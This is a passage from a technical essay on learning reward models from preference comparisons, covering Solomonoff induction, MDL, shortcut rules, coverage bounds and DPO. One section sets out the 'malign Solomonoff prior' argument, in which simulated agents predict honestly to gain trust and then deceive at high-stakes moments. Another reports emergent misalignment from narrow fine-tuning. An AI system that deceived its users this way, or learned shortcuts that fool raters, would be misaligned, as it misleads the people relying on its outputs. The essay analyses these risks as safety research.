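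Rathmanner and Hutter state the theorem for a predictor that must forecast an entire stream. The proof also works when the predictor is given the comparisons and forecasts only the labels, so it need not describe where prompts come from. The proof doesn't assume independent data, so a rater may judge many answers to the same prompt, and developers may choose each comparison after looking at the earlier labels.

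### Complex rules and noisy raters

Designers who use MDL have to choose a language for rules and a noise model. The universal prior already includes every choice that a program can express. Suppose that a statistician knows the right family of models and averages over it with some computable predictor $\xi$. Rathmanner and Hutter show that $M$ does almost as well:

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,M) \le D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi) + K(\xi)\ln 2 + O(1),$$

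where $D_n$ is the KL divergence over the first $n$ observations. This holds even if no program computes $\mu$ exactly. For a rater's bonus for politeness, for example, a program that averages over all possible values can be short. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, $M$ therefore loses only a fixed number of bits to a learner that assumes it. If the model is wrong and some other program describes the raters better, $M$ comes to rely on that one.

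Noise needs no separate treatment either. If a rater errs at random one time in ten, the source program needs a few extra bits to state that rate, and a few more if the rater errs more often on hard comparisons. The universal prior includes programs that represent the uneven errors that misled MDL in Grünwald and Langford's example. The predictor will also learn a rater's false beliefs, since they are part of the source too. A later section discusses this problem.

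### Why nobody can run it

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the obstacle to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can compute its forecast at each step and output a symbol to which the forecast gives a probability of at most one half. On the resulting sequence, the predictor loses at least one bit at every step and never converges. Therefore, no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence.

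One can approximate $M(D)$ from below by running more programs for longer. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, and its approximations can move up as well as down, so nobody can tell how close they are to the true value. Sterkenburg points out that a user has to stop somewhere. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, the method can't be implemented.

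### How much the language matters

The constant that separates description lengths in two programming languages may be enormous. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a 2015 result by Leike and Hutter on bad universal priors, which is that one can distribute the prior arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length by choosing the language.

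For example, suppose that in some language the one-bit program "1" forecasts every label as a fair coin toss, and every other program starts with 200,000 extra zeros. The language can still express everything, and Solomonoff's theorem still holds with 200,000 added to $k$. After 160,000 comparisons, the coin program has assigned the labels a probability of $2^{-160{,}000}$, while all other programs together have a prior weight of at most $2^{-200{,}000}$. The forecast is therefore still 50% to thousands of decimal places, whatever the labels were.

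The theorem gives no reason to reject this language, though nobody would choose it. The proof uses only that the true source has some positive weight $w$, which limits the excess code length to at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. Sterkenburg concludes from this that dominance explains the predictor's success and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He also cites a theorem that feeding computers biased coin tosses yields the same set of universal priors, and with biased tosses two programs of equal length can have different weights.

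This criticism seems right for unlimited data. With 160,000 labels, however, the weights largely determine what the learner predicts, so someone has to choose them well, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice. Sterkenburg advises studying the bias a learning method actually has and asking what kind of data it suits.

### Questions that nobody asks

Solomonoff's sum includes errors only on comparisons that somebody labels. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, after $n$ ones in a row, the prior $M$ gives the next observation a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$ of being a zero, up to a constant factor. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description, which also makes the program "print a million ones, then a zero" shorter.

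If observation continues, programs that predict exceptions cause few errors, because each loses its weight when its exception fails to occur. If the feedback stops at comparison 160,000, no later data can rule out the programs that change their behaviour at 160,001, so their influence depends only on the prior. The same is true of programs that make an exception for a topic on which nobody collected labels.

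### No free lunch

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that no language is inherently the simplest. They begin with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where 0 maps. The counting argument from the opening section, one of the *no free lunch* theorems, applies here too. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) fit these three examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers.

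A standard remedy is to use a small class of functions, because a small class is less likely to fit by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues use two functions to show why this is not enough:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

where $f_2$ is calculated modulo 19 (keep the remainder after dividing by 19). Both fit the data, but $f_1$ sends 0 to 0 and $f_2$ sends it to 9. The first belongs to the linear functions $ax+b$, of which there are $19^2 = 361$. The second belongs to the functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$, of which there are also 361. Most people feel that someone made up the second class to suit the data, but its size does not show this.

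Past experience alone cannot tell us which bias to use, because learning which bias worked on earlier problems is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature is born with one of the functions. Each day presents a number, and only creatures whose function gives the right answer survive. After 4, 8 and 11, all survivors agree on those three numbers. If the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one in 19 of them survives the next new number, which is no better than chance. Selection helps with new numbers only if the original population favoured some functions over others.

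### Simplicity relative to what one already has

Their proposed solution, which builds on work by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, is to favour rules that are *accessible*. You can send someone the text of *Hamlet* by writing it all out, sending a compressed file, giving a command that downloads it, or writing "Text of Hamlet" if they know where to find a copy. The length of the message depends on what the recipient already has. Ebtekar and colleagues use the term *information vantage point* for everything that a learner has. They represent it by a string $q$ that every program can consult, adding only the instructions for finding the right place to the program's length.

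We can describe $f_1$ in a few symbols, but to specify $f_2$ we need as much information as the three observations contain. A learner can guess $f_1$ after the first observation but has no comparable way to find $f_2$ before seeing all three.

Write $M^q$ for the universal predictor with access to $q$, and $p$ for the code of any rival predictor. Let $L$ be the number of bits that a predictor needs to encode the data $x$. The information that $p$ adds about $x$ is the number of bits that access to $p$ would save:

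$$I^q(p:x) = L(M^q, x) - L(M^{p,q}, x).$$

Their Theorem 3 then gives, for every rival and all data,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(p, x) \le I^q(p:x) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the underlying computer. The proof is short. With access to both strings, the universal predictor can run the rival's code, so $L(M^{p,q},x)$ exceeds $L(p,x)$ by at most a constant. Substituting this into the definition gives the result.

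So a rival can do much better than $M^q$ only if its code contains information about the data that $q$ lacks, such as a copy of the test answers. A second theorem shows that if a program $r$ generates the rival's code from $q$, even using random numbers, the code's information about the data is on average at most the length of $r$ plus a constant. Length alone gives a rival no advantage. A predictor that includes an endless list of random numbers has infinite length, but the list contains almost no information about the data.

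This is a substantial improvement on a guarantee whose bound grows with every bit needed to describe the source. If a better language is available, it is part of $q$, and a short program can use it. The constant $c$ remains, and the bound would still be useless on a computer that needed 200,000 bits for every useful program. Ebtekar and colleagues respond that one can choose a computer that keeps the constants small. More importantly, the result is comparative. They acknowledge that $M^q$ may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better. If nothing developers have contains information about some human preference, the theorem does not provide that information.

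### Preferences after pretraining

For learning preferences, the important quantity is therefore the length of the label rule given everything the learner already has. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a bound of this kind. After the first $n$ observations $x_{1:n}$, the expected total of all later errors, by another measure of the distance between forecasts, is at most

$$\big(K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big)\ln 2 + O(1),$$

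where $K(\mu \mid x_{1:n})$ is the length of the source program for someone who has the observations. They give the example of a sequence that repeats one image whose description takes a million bits. At the start, the bound is proportional to a million. After a single copy, "repeat that image" is enough to describe the rest, and the bound falls to a small constant.

*Pretraining* is the stage in which developers train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, before anyone compares its answers. If we treat the text as the past and the labels as the future, a rule may take far fewer bits to describe given the text than from scratch. Suppose, for illustration, that the text reduces a rule's description from a million bits to 2,000. The limit on the sum of $(p_t - q_t)^2$ then drops from 347,000 to 693. By the MDL bound for perfect labels, the number of comparisons needed for 1% error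 drops from 69 million to 139,000.

That lets researchers estimate what *Are magical categories relatively simple?* proposes. They can encode the labels with the prequential code from the previous section, starting from a pretrained model, and count the extra bits the code uses for learning. A later section describes experiments that change the pretraining data. But pretraining also shortens alternatives to the target, such as "prefer the answer that sounds confident", and shortening the target doesn't help against a shortcut that has shortened by the same amount.

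Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, study how past data can also make a solver faster. A universal solver can find a solution to any task whose solutions a program can check, but it may take $2^{\ell}$ times as long as the best specialised solver, where $\ell$ is that solver's length in bits. They show that each bit of information the training data share with the solution can halve the search time. They assume that someone supplies the checker or reward function, so their theory doesn't cover systems that have to learn the reward. Pretraining therefore speeds up the search for answers that a reward model scores highly, whether or not the scores are right.

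### Do language models approximate such a predictor?

The evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns a general bias towards simple functions. In an experiment Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave random weights to networks that compute yes-or-no functions. The chance of obtaining a given function fell roughly as $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length measured by a version of the Lempel–Ziv compression method. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that disproportionately many of a wide network's weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. They note that a narrow network is closely related to a short program but not identical to one, and that the consequences for practical training methods are still unknown.

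Other work studies *in-context learning*, in which a trained model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Wan and Mei argued in 2025 that this resembles Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the outputs of random programs with limited running time, so that it would approximate the predictor within its prompt. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that such training data don't determine the network's behaviour on new inputs, so its success there must come partly from a bias it had before training. According to Achille and Soatto, data drawn from the universal prior also contain nothing learnable that would speed up later tasks. This is a further difficulty for learning preferences, because a network trained only on random programs might have a good general bias but would have no information about people.

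Sterkenburg objects that the claim that a method approximates Solomonoff's predictor has very little content, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and cut-offs. The claim becomes testable only when its proponents name a language and a measure of closeness, as Mingard and colleagues did with Lempel–Ziv. In that form, the evidence supports a bias towards some kinds of simplicity in some networks. It doesn't justify applying the $K(\mu)\ln 2$ bound to a reward model, because every computable approximation loses the universal guarantee.

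### Agents inside the prior

Even the ideal predictor may be unsafe to rely on. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this in 2016, and Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Given enough time, intelligent beings could evolve in some of them. They might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions, and that they can influence those decisions by controlling the part of their universe that the program outputs as its forecast. They would first forecast accurately, so that their program gained weight, and then give a false forecast when it served their ends.

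The argument works only if their program can compete with the honest one on length. An honest program must specify both the laws of our universe and where the data are located in it, which may take many bits. The simulated beings can work out which data matter, so their program does not need extra bits to specify this.

Solomonoff's theorem still holds in this scenario. A program that makes a confident false forecast loses its weight as soon as the true label arrives. But the theorem limits only the total error. For a noiseless source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it allows up to 1,000 mistakes, all of which could occur on the forecasts with the highest stakes.

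Critics have replied that such beings would have no interest in many uses of the prior, such as testing whether a 64-bit string is random. Others object that the beings would have to control an unnatural output channel. Defenders answer that the honest program has to specify an output channel too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth came to give the argument some credence, though he still has many reservations. Solomonoff's predictor does not favor hypotheses on which it is itself a computation inside the world, and he thinks this mistake could make it open to manipulation. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument works without the details of Solomonoff's prior. If he is right, using a different prior might not remove the problem.

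The most practical reply is that present reward models do far too little computation to simulate a universe with a civilisation in it. Training adjusts the weights of a fixed-size network instead of searching through programs of every length and running time, and that network does only a limited amount of arithmetic for each answer.

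## What a preference for short rules does on cases the data do not cover

When two rules give the same answer on every training example, the data do not change the odds between them, and an MDL learner picks the shorter one. In the first batch of the opening example, the shorter rule is "prefer the longer answer".

The MDL error bound still holds, because it limits only the overall error rate on the training distribution, to which rare comparisons add little. If the shorter answer is correct in one comparison out of 10,000, the rule "prefer the longer answer" gets every such comparison wrong but has an error rate of only 0.01%. For a 1,000-bit target and 160,000 perfectly labelled comparisons, the bound allows an error rate of 0.44%. A rule can therefore fail on every case of some kind and still easily satisfy the bound.

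### Two small shortcuts

In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a shortcut for a target $f^*$ and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of training inputs is a rule $r$ with

$$r(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X}, \qquad |r| < |f^*|.$$

Their definition gives each function a single length, so a rule shorter than the target must be a different function and gives a different output on some input outside $\mathcal{X}$.

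In one example, the target rule accepts any string of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training inputs are all 31 binary strings of up to four symbols, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just these two strings fits all the data. It can be shorter than a rule that counts symbols, but it rejects 000111 and every longer string that the target accepts.

The other example uses graphs with two marked points. In the positive cases, the graph is a single ring and the marked points lie opposite each other. In the negative cases, the graph is two separate rings with one marked point on each. The target checks that both points are on the same ring and half its length apart. The shortcut checks only whether a path connects them, so it wrongly accepts two neighbouring points on one ring. Unlike the list of two strings, this shortcut is a sensible general rule.

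### Hiding what the rule should not use

A learner can use only the cues it can see. Yang and colleagues express this with an *observation function* $\Pi$, which takes a complete input $x$ and returns the part a learner may read. Applying $\Pi$ twice gives the same result as applying it once. They assume the right answer depends only on the visible part, so $f(x) = g(\Pi(x))$ for some rule $g$. A rule $p$ is *invariant* if it gives the same answer to a training input and any other input with the same visible part.

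Their Proposition 7 is that an invariant rule that fits the training data is right on every input whose visible part occurred in training. If $x'$ has the same visible part as the training input $x$, then

$$p(x') = p(x) = g(\Pi(x)) = g(\Pi(x')).$$

The first step uses invariance, the second uses the fit to the training data, and the third holds because the visible parts are equal. Unlike the MDL bound, this result doesn't depend on how often $x'$ occurs, but it doesn't cover new visible parts.

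Theorem 8 concerns a learner that reads complete inputs. Let $L_\Pi$ be the length of the shortest rule that gives the right training answers when it reads only $\Pi(x)$, the visible part of each input $x$. If a rule $p$ fits the training data when it reads complete inputs and is shorter than $L_\Pi$, then there is a training input $x$ that $p$ answers correctly when given all of $x$ but incorrectly when given only $\Pi(x)$.

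To prove this, suppose $p(\Pi(x)) = p(x)$ for every training input $x$. Then $p$ would give the right training answers from the visible parts alone. It would be one of the rules over which $L_\Pi$ takes the minimum, so $L_\Pi \le |p|$, which contradicts the assumption. So $p(\Pi(x)) \ne p(x)$ for some training input $x$. The target gives $x$ and $\Pi(x)$ the same answer because they have the same visible part, so $p$ is wrong on $\Pi(x)$.

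A rule that is shorter because it reads the surroundings therefore fails on at least one training example once the surroundings are removed. Yang and colleagues also show that a learner can pick a rule that isn't invariant even when that rule is no shorter. If the training set includes every visible part on its own, reading the surroundings can't shorten the rule, because $p$ already has to answer those inputs correctly. Other changes to the surroundings may still mislead the learner.

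### An experiment with nested arithmetic

Yang and colleagues tested this on expressions such as add(square(2), double(4)), with arithmetic modulo 10. A program evaluates an expression by opening a subproblem for each part and passing the result back, and records every step. Two small transformer networks, with about 11 million parameters each, learned to produce these steps from the same expressions. One network received the full record of the calculation so far, while the other received only the current subproblem and the results returned to it.

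When the training and test expressions came from the same distribution, both networks were almost perfectly accurate, though the full-record network needed more examples. Another test used only records of up to 595 tokens (words, digits and symbols) for training and longer ones for testing.

| Length of the record, relative to the training limit | Current subproblem only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
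| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit at random succeeds 10% of the time, so the full-record network has lost almost all of its ability by twice the training length. The networks learn a separate vector for each position in the text, and short records leave the vectors for late positions untrained. That alone could account for much of the collapse, so the collapse doesn't prove that the network had learned a shortcut.

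The better evidence comes from six tests with planted shortcuts. In one of them, the expression is add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long subproblem with value $z$. In the training data, Y always makes the final answer equal $z$. If $z$ is 3, for example, then $3^4 = 81$, which is 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A network with the full record can skip the arithmetic and copy $z$ from earlier in the text. The restricted network receives only the 1, which could also have come from a $z$ of 1, 7 or 9.

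At test time, Y was random. The full-record network, which was always right on the training distribution, scored 7.0% and answered $z$ in 92.7% of cases. The restricted network scored 87.3%. Across all six tests, the full-record network scored at most 14.7% and gave the shortcut's answer in 70% to 99% of cases, while the restricted network scored 86% to 99.7%. Longer records can't explain these failures, because the test expressions contained the same kinds of subproblems as the training expressions.

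Yang and colleagues left out versions in which the visible part revealed $z$, because the restricted network can learn the shortcut in those versions too. Restricting what the network sees therefore helps only against cues outside the visible part.

### Which features matter in a preference

Theorem 8 is not specific to arithmetic. A reward model takes the whole prompt and answer as input, and if an incidental feature allows a shorter rule that fits the labels, a learner that favours short rules will use that feature. Designers can hide features they know are irrelevant, such as the name of the system that wrote an answer or the order in which the rater saw the two answers.

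Length is harder to hide than the subproblems in the arithmetic task, where markers in the text show the researchers exactly what to conceal. Whether an answer is correct can depend on any word in it, so the network has to read all the words, and it can then count them. The theorem also assumes that the labels depend only on the visible part. If raters favour long answers, no rule that ignores length will fit the labels.

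Perhaps a learner could find out from the data which features matter. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that inputs and labels alone are not enough for this. In their example, each image has a shape and a colour. The shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time. Two explanations fit:

- The shape determines the label, with 25% slips. The colour merely goes along with the label, 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
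- The colour determines the label, with 15% slips. The shape merely goes along with the label, 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

Once the two halves are mixed, both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of shape, colour and label, so no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations. If each example is marked with its half, one can check which feature agrees with the label at the same rate in both halves.

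Lin and colleagues built both datasets from images of handwritten digits and tested the learners on images where the misleading feature usually indicated the wrong answer. When shape was the real cause, a method that had to guess the grouping scored 67.2%, and a method that received the true grouping scored 66.4%. When colour was the real cause, the first method scored 17.8% and the second 84.7%.

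Human feedback could be grouped this way by topic, date or group of raters. Comparing the groups would expose a cue whose relation to the labels varies between them. But if raters in every group favour long answers to the same degree, length will look as stable as correctness.

### How many comparisons it takes to reject a shortcut

Suppose that "prefer the longer answer" is 100 bits shorter than "prefer the correct answer", and that raters flip 25% of their labels at random. On a separating comparison, the rule that matches the label gives it a probability of 75% and the other gives it 25%. Each such label therefore moves the odds by a factor of three, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Three labels in four favour the target, so the average gain is

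$$0.75 \times 1.58 - 0.25 \times 1.58 \approx 0.79 \text{ bits}.$$

It takes about 126 separating comparisons to make up 100 bits. If one comparison in 10,000 separates the rules, the learner needs about 1.26 million comparisons in total. In general, for a gap of $\Delta$ bits, a share $q$ of separating comparisons and a flip rate $\eta$, the number of comparisons is

$$N \approx \frac{\Delta}{q\,(1-2\eta)\,\log_2\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}}.$$

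The table applies this to a gap of 100 bits.

| Labels flipped | Evidence per separating comparison | Separating comparisons needed | Total if 1 in 100 separates | Total if 1 in 10,000 separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.50 bits | 15 | 1,500 | 154,000 |
| 10% | 2.54 bits | 39 | 3,900 | 394,000 |
| 25% | 0.79 bits | 126 | 12,600 | 1.26 million |
| 40% | 0.12 bits | 855 | 85,500 | 8.5 million |

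The number of comparisons needed is proportional to the gap, so a gap of 10 bits needs a tenth as many as a gap of 100 bits, and a gap of 1,000 bits needs ten times as many. It is also inversely proportional to the share of separating comparisons. Noise matters relatively little at low flip rates, but the evidence per comparison falls towards zero as the flip rate approaches 50%.

If one comparison in 10,000 separates a shortcut from the target, 160,000 comparisons will contain about 16 that do. With 25% noise, these 16 provide about 13 bits of evidence, less than two characters of plain text. A preference for short rules will therefore probably still favor any shortcut that is more than 13 bits shorter than the target.

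These are break-even points. After 126 separating comparisons, random variation in the labels could leave the total evidence about 15 bits (one standard deviation) above or below the required 100. To be about 98% sure of rejecting the shortcut, the learner needs around 170 separating comparisons, or 1.7 million comparisons in total. Doubling the weight on a rule's length, which protected MDL against memorising random slips, also doubles every number in the table except the evidence per comparison.

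The calculation depends heavily on the flips being random. Suppose raters are more easily fooled when the wrong answer is longer, so they flip 40% of the labels on separating comparisons, while the learner still assumes 25%. The average evidence per comparison falls to 0.32 bits, and the learner needs 315 separating comparisons. If raters flip more than half of those labels, each additional comparison favours the shortcut on average.

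A developer may be able to correct the shortcut by writing comparisons in which the correct answer is shorter, but only if they already suspect it. By these numbers, fewer than 200 such comparisons have the same effect as more than a million ordinary ones.

### More data can also lead away from the target

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off in neural networks. Each rule's total is its fixed length plus an average number of extra bits per label, so the total grows linearly with the number of labels. The learner switches from one rule to another when the other rule's total becomes smaller.

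Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour was an easy but unreliable cue. In another version, small watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but using them required memorising many random patterns. They estimated the length of each rule with the prequential code, by training networks on images in which only one feature was informative. From these lengths, they calculated the dataset sizes at which networks should switch to another feature, and compared them with the sizes at which trained networks did. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The calculation was based on networks using one feature at a time, but real networks can use two at once, so they switched gradually.

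As the dataset grew, the networks moved from colour to shape, the intended rule, in one case and eventually from shape to watermarks in the other. There can therefore be a range of dataset sizes in which the networks follow the intended rule, while with less data they follow a simpler rule and with more data a more complicated one.

In the opening example, the more complicated rival is "prefer the answer that the rater takes to be correct". As before, suppose this rule is 1,000 bits longer than the target and false beliefs decide 5% of the labels. With 25% random flips, its total description becomes shorter than the target's after about 25,000 comparisons. If one comparison in 100 separates the target from the length rule, the target has the shortest total description between about 12,600 and 25,000 comparisons. If only one in 10,000 does, the target never has the shortest total description,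 and the learner switches from the length rule directly to the rule about raters' beliefs at around 28,000 comparisons. With these lengths, the target has the shortest total description at some point only if more than one comparison in 200 separates it from the length rule.

### When the shortest rule is the intended one

A rule based on a cue like length stays short only if the cue works almost everywhere in the data, because each exception makes the rule longer. Suppose an exception for one topic, such as "in programming questions, prefer the answer whose code runs", takes 30 bits, and the concept of correctness takes 100. If all the separating comparisons are about programming, the learner will add the one exception, and even a million such comparisons won't change its choice. If they come from four topics, the exceptions take 120 bits, so the general concept is shorter.

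When the separating comparisons are spread over 50 topics, three per topic are enough to favour the intended rule. An exception shortens the total description only if it covers about 38 separating comparisons from its own topic, while all 150 count towards justifying the general concept. A preference for short rules favours the intended rule when the data are varied enough that every simple cue fails somewhere and the learner's language can express the intended concept briefly. It favours a shortcut when one cue, with a few exceptions, fits nearly all the data.

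Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, give examples of both outcomes. In one, the preference for short rules kept the learner from fitting accidents of its sample. They started from networks that model simple artificial languages exactly and let an evolutionary search modify them. For strings of some a's followed by the same number of b's, the exact network takes 139 bits. When the search minimised description length, the network stayed at 139 bits and was almost exactly right on a test set of all strings up to a certain length. When the search instead used a standard penalty on the squared weights, the result was a 600-bit network that fitted the training strings better but needed 11% more bits than the optimum on the test set. Without any penalty, the excess was 13%.

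On a small fragment of English, the exact network the researchers built by hand took 870 bits to describe. The search for short descriptions replaced it with a shortcut, a 414-bit network that encoded the training sentences equally well but gave zero probability to at least one correct next word in the test set. All these experiments started the search from an exact solution, so they show which networks the objective prefers, but not whether a search from scratch would find them.

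In some cases, the shortest rule that fits the data is also provably right on inputs of every length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If the target has $c$ states, a learner that sees the correct labels of all strings of up to $2c-2$ symbols and picks the smallest machine that fits will always recover it. This works because any two machines with at most $c$ states that label some string differently also do so on a string of at most that length, so the data rule out every wrong machine of that size. For ten states, the learner needs all 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols, and for twenty states it needs about 550 billion strings.

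For richer rules, nobody can calculate how much data is enough. Balanced strings belong to the context-free languages, which rewriting rules can generate by nesting patterns inside each other. For each such language, examples up to some maximum length are enough, but Chen and colleagues prove that no program can compute a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. If a program could, it could also decide whether two grammars generate the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length, which is known to be impossible. A rule for human preferences presumably needs a language at least as rich, so even someone who knew the rule's exact description length could not calculate from it how varied the comparisons have to be.

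Large language models can learn a general concept instead of a narrow one, even when nobody wants the general one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes models that gave stereotypically evil answers on unrelated subjects after developers fine-tuned them on a narrow set of harmful examples. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict this. The models could learn the narrow behaviour alone, but the general one was more efficient and more stable. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the same work, "efficient" means a lower training loss, even after allowing for the size of the change to the model, and "stable" means that small disturbances harm performance less. When the researchers continued training a model with the narrow behaviour but removed the penalty they had been using, it returned to the general behaviour.

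The size of a change to a network's weights has a similar function here to description length, though the two are not the same. Pretraining has apparently made "behave badly" learnable with a smaller change than "give bad advice on this one subject". The same mechanism would help a learner choose "prefer the correct answer" over a list of exceptions, provided that correctness is the general concept that best fits the labels.

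## Statistical theory of learning rewards from comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. This includes differences between answers that no rater compared directly, because answer A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. If no chain of comparisons connects two answers, the difference between their scores stays unknown. For example, if raters compare long answers only with long ones and short answers only with short ones, we can add five points to every long answer without changing the model's predictions for any comparison the raters made.

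With finitely many labels, each estimated reward difference has some error. The size of this error depends on which comparisons the data contain, and statistical theory quantifies that dependence with measures of coverage.

### Coverage in a linear model

Most answers that a reward model has to score appear in no comparison, so it must infer their scores from features that they share with other answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of features:

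$$r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ features of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, such as the numbers in a language model's last internal layer, and $\theta^*$ contains the true weights. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that make the $n$ labels most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

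$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot z_i\big)^2 \le C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left side is the average squared error of the predicted score differences over the comparisons in the data. The number $\gamma$ is about 0.2 if scores lie between −1 and 1, and about 0.007 if they lie between −5 and 5, which raises the data requirement almost 900-fold. Large differences are hard to measure because they produce nearly identical labels: a six-point lead wins 99.8% of comparisons and a seven-point lead 99.9%.

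Suppose there are two features, correctness and politeness, and every comparison pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one that is equally polite. Each $z_i$ is then $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and the left side reduces to the squared error in the weight of correctness. A million labels would determine that weight very precisely without constraining the weight of politeness. They therefore couldn't determine whether the chatbot should choose a correct but rude answer over a polite but incorrect one.

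Zhu and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*. Let $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ be the matrix that records how much the features vary within comparisons, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average features of the best answers. The coefficient is

$$\Lambda = \big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi - v)\big\|,$$

where $v$ is a fixed reference point and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse defined. The loss from using the learned scores, meaning how far the chosen answers fall short of the best ones, is then at most

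$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\Lambda,$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights. In the example, let $\bar\phi - v = (1,1)$, and suppose that politeness differs in a share $q$ of comparisons, independently of correctness. For negligible $\lambda$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{1+1/q}$.

| Share of comparisons in which politeness differs | Coverage coefficient | Data needed, relative to the first row |
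|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| None | unbounded | no amount is enough |

As with separating comparisons, the amount of data needed is roughly inversely proportional to $q$. In the last row, a positive $\lambda$ keeps the coefficient finite. But if $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, the coefficient grows like $\sqrt n$, which cancels the gain from more data and leaves the bound at a constant multiple of $B$.

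The reference point $v$ matters when a feature never varies. If all answers are equally polite, both in the data and in use, choosing a $v$ with the same politeness removes the second feature from the coefficient. A feature that is constant in the data is therefore a problem only if it varies among the answers the chatbot can give.

### Acting on uncertain scores

This guarantee holds for a cautious policy, chosen to maximize the lowest average score compatible with the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which a policy that maximizes the fitted scores instead loses at least 0.1 points on average for any $n$ above 1, while the cautious policy's loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

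In a hypothetical case, raters have compared a good answer with a standard one thousands of times, but a bad answer with the standard one only once. The good answer is one point better than the standard, and the bad answer is one point worse. The bad answer has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the fit gives it the highest score the model permits, and the trusting policy picks it. More comparisons between the other two answers won't prevent this. The cautious policy avoids the bad answer because a single win is compatible with a low score.

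Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ across all problems with a coverage coefficient of at most $\Lambda$, so a better algorithm can't make up for poor coverage. Nobody can compute the cautious policy exactly for large neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot as a substitute.

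### Training without a separate reward model

How well that substitute works depends on where developers apply it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. It scores an answer $y$ as $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained and starting chatbots give $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. DPO is *offline*, meaning it uses only the answers in the dataset. An *online* method has the chatbot write new answers during training, scores them with a reward model instead of human raters, and computes the penalty on them.

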